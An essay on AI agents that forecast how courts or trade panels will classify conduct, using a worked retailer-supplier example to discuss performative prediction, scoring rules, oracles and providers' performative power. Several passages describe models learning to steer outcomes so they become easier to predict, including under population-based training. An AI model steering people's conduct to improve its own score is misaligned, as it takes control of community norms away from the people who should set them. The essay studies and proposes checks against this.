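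But advance questions could also reveal things that courts never hear. The farmers who had given up spraying crops from drones could ask about a more precise drone without risking a lawsuit. The institution might let a few farms try it and measure how much the spray drifts. That would reduce the bias in judges' information that Hadfield described in 1992.

The US tax authority already gives advance answers, though slowly. For a fee, it issues private letter rulings on planned transactions. A ruling protects the taxpayer who asked for it, but other taxpayers can't use it as precedent, and someone who disagrees with the authority's view can still argue the point in court. Official answers for agents could likewise protect owners who rely on them but leave judges free to disagree. Cautious agents would rarely choose to go to court, though, so the institution might have to pay for some challenges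 and waive the penalty for owners who bring them in good faith.

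## Which classification should an agent predict?

The question "how would the community classify this?" is ambiguous once agents influence the answer, whether an agent queries an official service or makes its own forecast. It could refer to the current label, the eventual label after all agents have acted on their forecasts, or the label people would give if agents had no effect on them.

Suppose a trade association has a panel that hears complaints about retailers who keep buying from suppliers accused of tax evasion. The panel looks partly at what other retailers do. If no retailers drop accused suppliers, it condemns 50 percent of those it judges. That rate rises by 4.5 points for every 10 percent of retailers that drop them, reaching 95 percent if all do. Before AI agents, 20 percent of retailers dropped accused suppliers, so the panel condemned 59 percent of those it judged. Then half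 the retailers handed the decision to agents built on the same model. The model overestimated the panel's severity, so these agents all dropped accused suppliers. The other half behaved as before, so 60 percent of retailers now drop accused suppliers, and the panel condemns 77 percent of the retailers it judges for keeping them.

Losing a good supplier is expensive, so an agent drops one only if it predicts a more than 70 percent chance of condemnation. The rest of the trade is about to adopt agents too. The table shows what would happen if every agent predicted the same thing.

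| What the agents predict | Forecast | What they do | Panel's rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current label | 77% | drop | 95% |
| Eventual label | 95% or 50% | drop or keep | 95% or 50% |
| Uninfluenced label | 59% | keep | 50% |

The current label is the easiest to defend. Anyone can check it against recent decisions, and an owner who follows it can cite a standard that existed at the time. But it goes out of date because agents act on it, and in the example the forecast ends up 18 points too low. The current label also includes the effect of the first agents' mistake.

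The eventual label matters more to an owner whose dispute will take two years to reach the panel. A forecast of 95 percent is still correct after every agent has acted on it. A forecast of 50 percent would also be correct, because the agents would then all keep their suppliers. Which forecast is right depends on what the other agents predict, not just on the retailers' own views, so a developer whose model runs all the agents is in effect choosing the norm.

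The uninfluenced label will appeal to anyone who thinks that the people in a trade should set its norms. Its main difficulty is that nobody can observe it once agents are widespread. Even retailers who still decide for themselves react to what the agents do, and old records become outdated. In ten years, a tax scandal unrelated to AI might have made the 59 percent figure wrong, and agents that still relied on that figure would keep the norm from changing. The label can also mislead an owner, whose chance of being condemned today is 77 percent rather than 59.

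Agents that try to predict the uninfluenced label also change the norm. If they all keep their suppliers, the panel's rate falls from 59 to 50 percent. It would stay at 59 percent only if a fifth of the agents dropped accused suppliers, as a fifth of the retailers used to.

### When accuracy rewards steering

A developer who simply rewards accuracy still favours some norms over others. If an event has probability p and the forecast is also p, the expected squared error is p(1 − p). That is 0.25 for the stable prediction of 50 percent and 0.0475 for the one of 95 percent. Both forecasts are correct, but the panel is easier to predict when it condemns nearly everyone. Training that rewards low error therefore favours a model that forecasts 95 percent and so brings that norm about. If the lenient norm had meant a 2 percent rate, the same reward would have favoured leniency.

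Other common ways of scoring forecasts have the same problem. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster who can't affect the event does best, on average, only by reporting its true belief. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proved that under any such rule, a stable prediction that lies between two others never gets the best score. In one of its examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and the stable predictions are 10, 60 and 90 percent. The expected squared error is 0.24 at 60 percent and 0.09 at both 10 and 90, so the AI would score equally well whether a run was unlikely or likely.

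As in the earlier example of legal claims, the forecast with the best score usually isn't stable. With the same feedback strength of one fifth, it can be wrong by up to 10 points under squared error. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that make this error as small as desired. But these rules have to reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others, like paying an expert millions for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. If there are three or more possible outcomes, such as a win, a loss and a partial award, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error.

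Their alternative is the repeated retraining described earlier, which doesn't reward the model for changing outcomes. But if there are several stable predictions, the starting point determines which one the model reaches, so an early mistake can still decide the norm. In the trade example, once every retailer uses the model, retraining from a forecast of 77 percent leads to 95 percent, and retraining from 59 percent leads to 50 percent.

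Whether a model learns to steer also depends on how developers select among models. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive hidden if a model doesn't act on it. In one of the paper's tests, a model had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the intended answer was zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one made the other less variable in the next round, and so easier to predict. Models with ordinary training didn't use this strategy, but models often did under population-based training, which runs several models side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In a simulated news feed, the same kind of selection made users' interests change sooner, faster and by more.

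Something similar could happen with legal forecasts. A developer that runs different versions in different cities and keeps the most accurate one might be keeping the version that made its local court more predictable. Customers who switch to the most accurate tool would have the same effect. The developer could rotate the versions between cities so that none benefits from its own earlier influence. Krueger and colleagues tried a similar remedy, which worked in their simple tests but not in the news feed.

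A developer could also look for steering by comparing a model's errors before and after release. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, or fitting the existing data better, from steering, or moving the data somewhere easier to predict. Suppose every retailer uses a model that forecasts 50 percent, and a new version forecasts 95 percent. On existing rulings, the new version's squared error is 0.4525, compared with 0.25 for the old version. After the new version is released and retailers change their conduct, its error drops to 0.0475. That pattern should make a developer suspect steering, although a new law could also produce it.

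### Forecasts that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, designed to predict the uninfluenced outcome. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone and later scores it automatically against what happened. If people read the answer, the oracle gets no reward. It therefore does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer, and it gains nothing by manipulating readers.

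They trained a simple version of the oracle to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, the oracle should answer 6, but publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would be correct after publication. As intended, the oracle's forecasts became accurate when they stayed hidden and remained wrong when people read them.

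Hiding one agent's answer doesn't remove the influence of thousands of others answering the same question. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first may then predict a world in which people have read the second's answer. In the trade example, hiding one retailer's forecast leaves all the other agents running, so the panel's rate stays at about 77 percent. To observe the uninfluenced rate, the association would have to switch off every agent in the trade until the old habits returned.

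*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which people always receive the answer, but in the agent's internal model of the future, nobody reads it. The agent then needs a good model of a community without AI influence, and the evidence for such a model is disappearing.

Later work has looked at conditional forecasts, which give a separate prediction for each way people might respond. An agent could report a rate of 50 percent if no retailer drops accused suppliers, 59 percent if a fifth do, and 95 percent if all do. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that the correct values for such forecasts can stay the same whatever the forecaster reports. In the example, this requires that forecasts affect the panel only through what retailers do, and that nothing else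 influences both the retailers and the panel. The first condition would fail if panel members read the forecasts.

Conditional forecasts suit the trade example well because all three targets are points on the same schedule. The agent can report the whole schedule, and the remaining uncertainty is how many retailers will drop their suppliers.

Scoring conditional forecasts is harder, because only one of the conditions comes true. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives an example with two options that have a 50 percent and a 25 percent chance of success. If the forecaster falsely gives the better option a 20 percent chance, the decision-maker picks the worse one. Its result is easier to predict, so the forecaster gets a better score on average. Hudson proposes using two forecasters and rewarding each for the difference between its score and the other's. An easier question then raises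 both scores equally, so neither gains. Hudson proved that this works if both forecasters know the true probabilities, and it also worked in a small simulation. But the proof assumes a single decision-maker, whereas thousands of retailers decide separately.

As another remedy, Boeken and colleagues suggest scoring only the gap between the forecast, p, and the true rate. This leaves out the unavoidable uncertainty that makes 50 percent score worse than 95. One ruling isn't enough to estimate the squared gap, but two independent rulings on the same kind of case are. If y₁ and y₂ are 1 for condemnation and 0 otherwise, (p − y₁)(p − y₂) equals the squared gap on average. The gap is zero for both stable predictions, so neither has an advantage. Using a model that includes audits, Chan had earlier found a simple class of scoring rules that don't reward manipulation (*Scoring Rules for Performative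 Binary Prediction*, 2022). None of these remedies determines which stable prediction the trade should end up with.

### Who answers for a norm that nobody chose

If one of 10,000 retailers starts dropping accused suppliers, the panel's rate rises by 0.0045 points. We can't sensibly hold any single owner or agent responsible for the new norm, but the company that provides the model has much more influence.

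In 2022 Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner proposed a measure of this influence, called performative power, for digital platforms. It is the largest average change that a firm could cause in a population through any of the actions open to it:

P = max over f of the average over u of E[d(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is what person u does now, z_f(u) is what u would do if the firm took action f, and d measures the difference between the two. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner think the measure could inform antitrust investigations of platforms.

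In principle, this measure of power also applies to a model behind millions of agents. Suppose a retailer that changes its conduct counts as 1 and any other as 0. If half the trade uses the model, switching its advice from "drop" to "keep" would change what half the retailers do, so the provider's power is 0.5. An individual retailer's power over the trade is 0.0001. The provider's effect on the panel could also be measured, and the panel's rate would fall from 77 to 54.5 percent. A provider could estimate such effects by giving randomly chosen trades different default advice and comparing what their panels did.

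The measure works less well if several providers make the same mistake. If ten providers each serve 5 percent of the retailers, each has a power of only 0.05, even if their models all make the same error and together influence half the trade. A regulator would have to calculate the power of the whole group, or of something the providers share, such as training data.

A provider can also have power over the result without being at fault for it. It might not have wanted either norm, and the owners who told their agents to avoid trouble contributed too. Giving providers duties that grow with their power may make more sense than looking for someone to blame afterwards. A provider with a large share of a trade might have to test new versions on a small part of that trade and publish how conduct and rulings changed.

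An agent working for one small retailer has almost no influence on the norm, so it can reasonably predict the label its owner will face. The agent's provider should also estimate the label the trade would give without the model's influence, to check how the model is affecting the trade.

### People's norms and Smith's spectator

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell argue that AI agents should at least not displace people's power to determine their communities' norms, laws and values. They also want agents to predict punishment, adjust to it and take part in it, for instance by refusing to deal with firms that flout the law. If agents did not take part, people who deal with them would have less reason to obey the law. These goals conflict in the trade example, where agents that predict condemnation and join the boycott push the panel's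 rate towards 95 percent, although four fifths of the retailers kept accused suppliers when they decided for themselves.

People can keep their power over norms even if AI changes some of them. Technology and powerful firms have always influenced norms, and the retailers might come to agree that dropping accused suppliers is right. It matters more whether they could still reverse the norm if they disagreed. At 95 percent this would be hard, because any retailer who kept an accused supplier would almost certainly be condemned, and nobody could see how many others wanted to keep theirs.

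The essay also draws on the eighteenth-century philosopher and economist Adam Smith, who distinguished avoiding blame from avoiding blameworthiness. For Smith, a moral person imagines an impartial, well-informed spectator and avoids doing anything that is "the natural and proper object of blame", even if nobody would blame them for it. An agent that only avoids blame would drop the supplier at 95 percent, while one concerned with blameworthiness would also consider whether the accusation was credible and whether it was fair to ruin a business before a court had ruled.

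But someone has to decide what deserves blame. If millions of agents relied on a moral view that their developer had given them, they would displace people's power more directly than forecasts do. If they predicted what fair and informed members of the community would say, they would again be forecasting labels, though from better judges. The essay's formal measure of compliance doesn't fully capture Smith's distinction. Once the norm had moved, the measure would count keeping the supplier as a violation, even though Smith's spectator could disagree with the entire trade.

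Smith's distinction still helps limit what an agent infers from a forecast. The likelihood that an act will be punished or condemned doesn't determine whether it is wrong. As Hart argued about judges, someone who has to decide needs reasons as well as a prediction.

### Leaving room for human judgment

An agent could refer a case to its owner whenever the targets would lead it to different actions. If a court's conviction of the supplier is final, all the forecasts might be well above the 70 percent threshold, and the agent can drop the supplier. If there is only an accusation, the current label of 77 percent and the uninfluenced label of 59 percent fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so the agent asks. To do this, the agent needs at least a rough estimate of the uninfluenced label. If the owners then decide as they used to, about a fifth of them will drop the supplier, and the panel's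 rate will move back towards 59 percent.

This is probably the easiest option to adopt, since it needs no new institution. But a retailer with thousands of suppliers can't review many cases, and owners who see the agent's recommendation first might just accept it, as the prosecutors in Shanghai tended to do. So the agent should present the facts and ask for a decision before it shows its forecast.

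Agents can also help people challenge a norm. The essay lists two useful abilities: distinguishing violations meant to contest a norm from accidental ones, and explaining the likely benefits and drawbacks to the owner. An agent could regularly report which options and claims it had rejected only because of a forecast. A retailer who disagreed with the norm could then keep a supplier openly and defend the decision before the panel. Few would volunteer if they expected to lose 95 percent of the time, so the association might have to waive the penalty for declared challenges. It would also have to limit the number of these challenges, or large firms could describe ordinary violations as test cases.

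Finally, the association could ask members who don't use agents to judge written descriptions of cases, and keep their judgments as a reference. About 100 independent judgments would have a margin of error of 10 points, small enough to distinguish 59 percent from 77. But these members still work in a trade where most retailers drop accused suppliers, and their opinions may change with the norm. Their answers would show what people think without an agent's advice, which isn't the same as what they would think if there were no agents.

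Comparing similar trades could give a better estimate of the uninfluenced label. Suppose 40 percent of retailers drop accused suppliers in one trade and 60 percent do in another, and the trades' panels have rates of 68 and 77 percent. Extending a straight line through these two points back to 20 percent, the share before agents, gives an estimate of 59 percent. This estimate depends on assuming that the relationship is linear and that the trades would otherwise have had the same norm. Researchers would also have to collect the data before agents are common everywhere, because the method needs trades that differ in how much they use agents.
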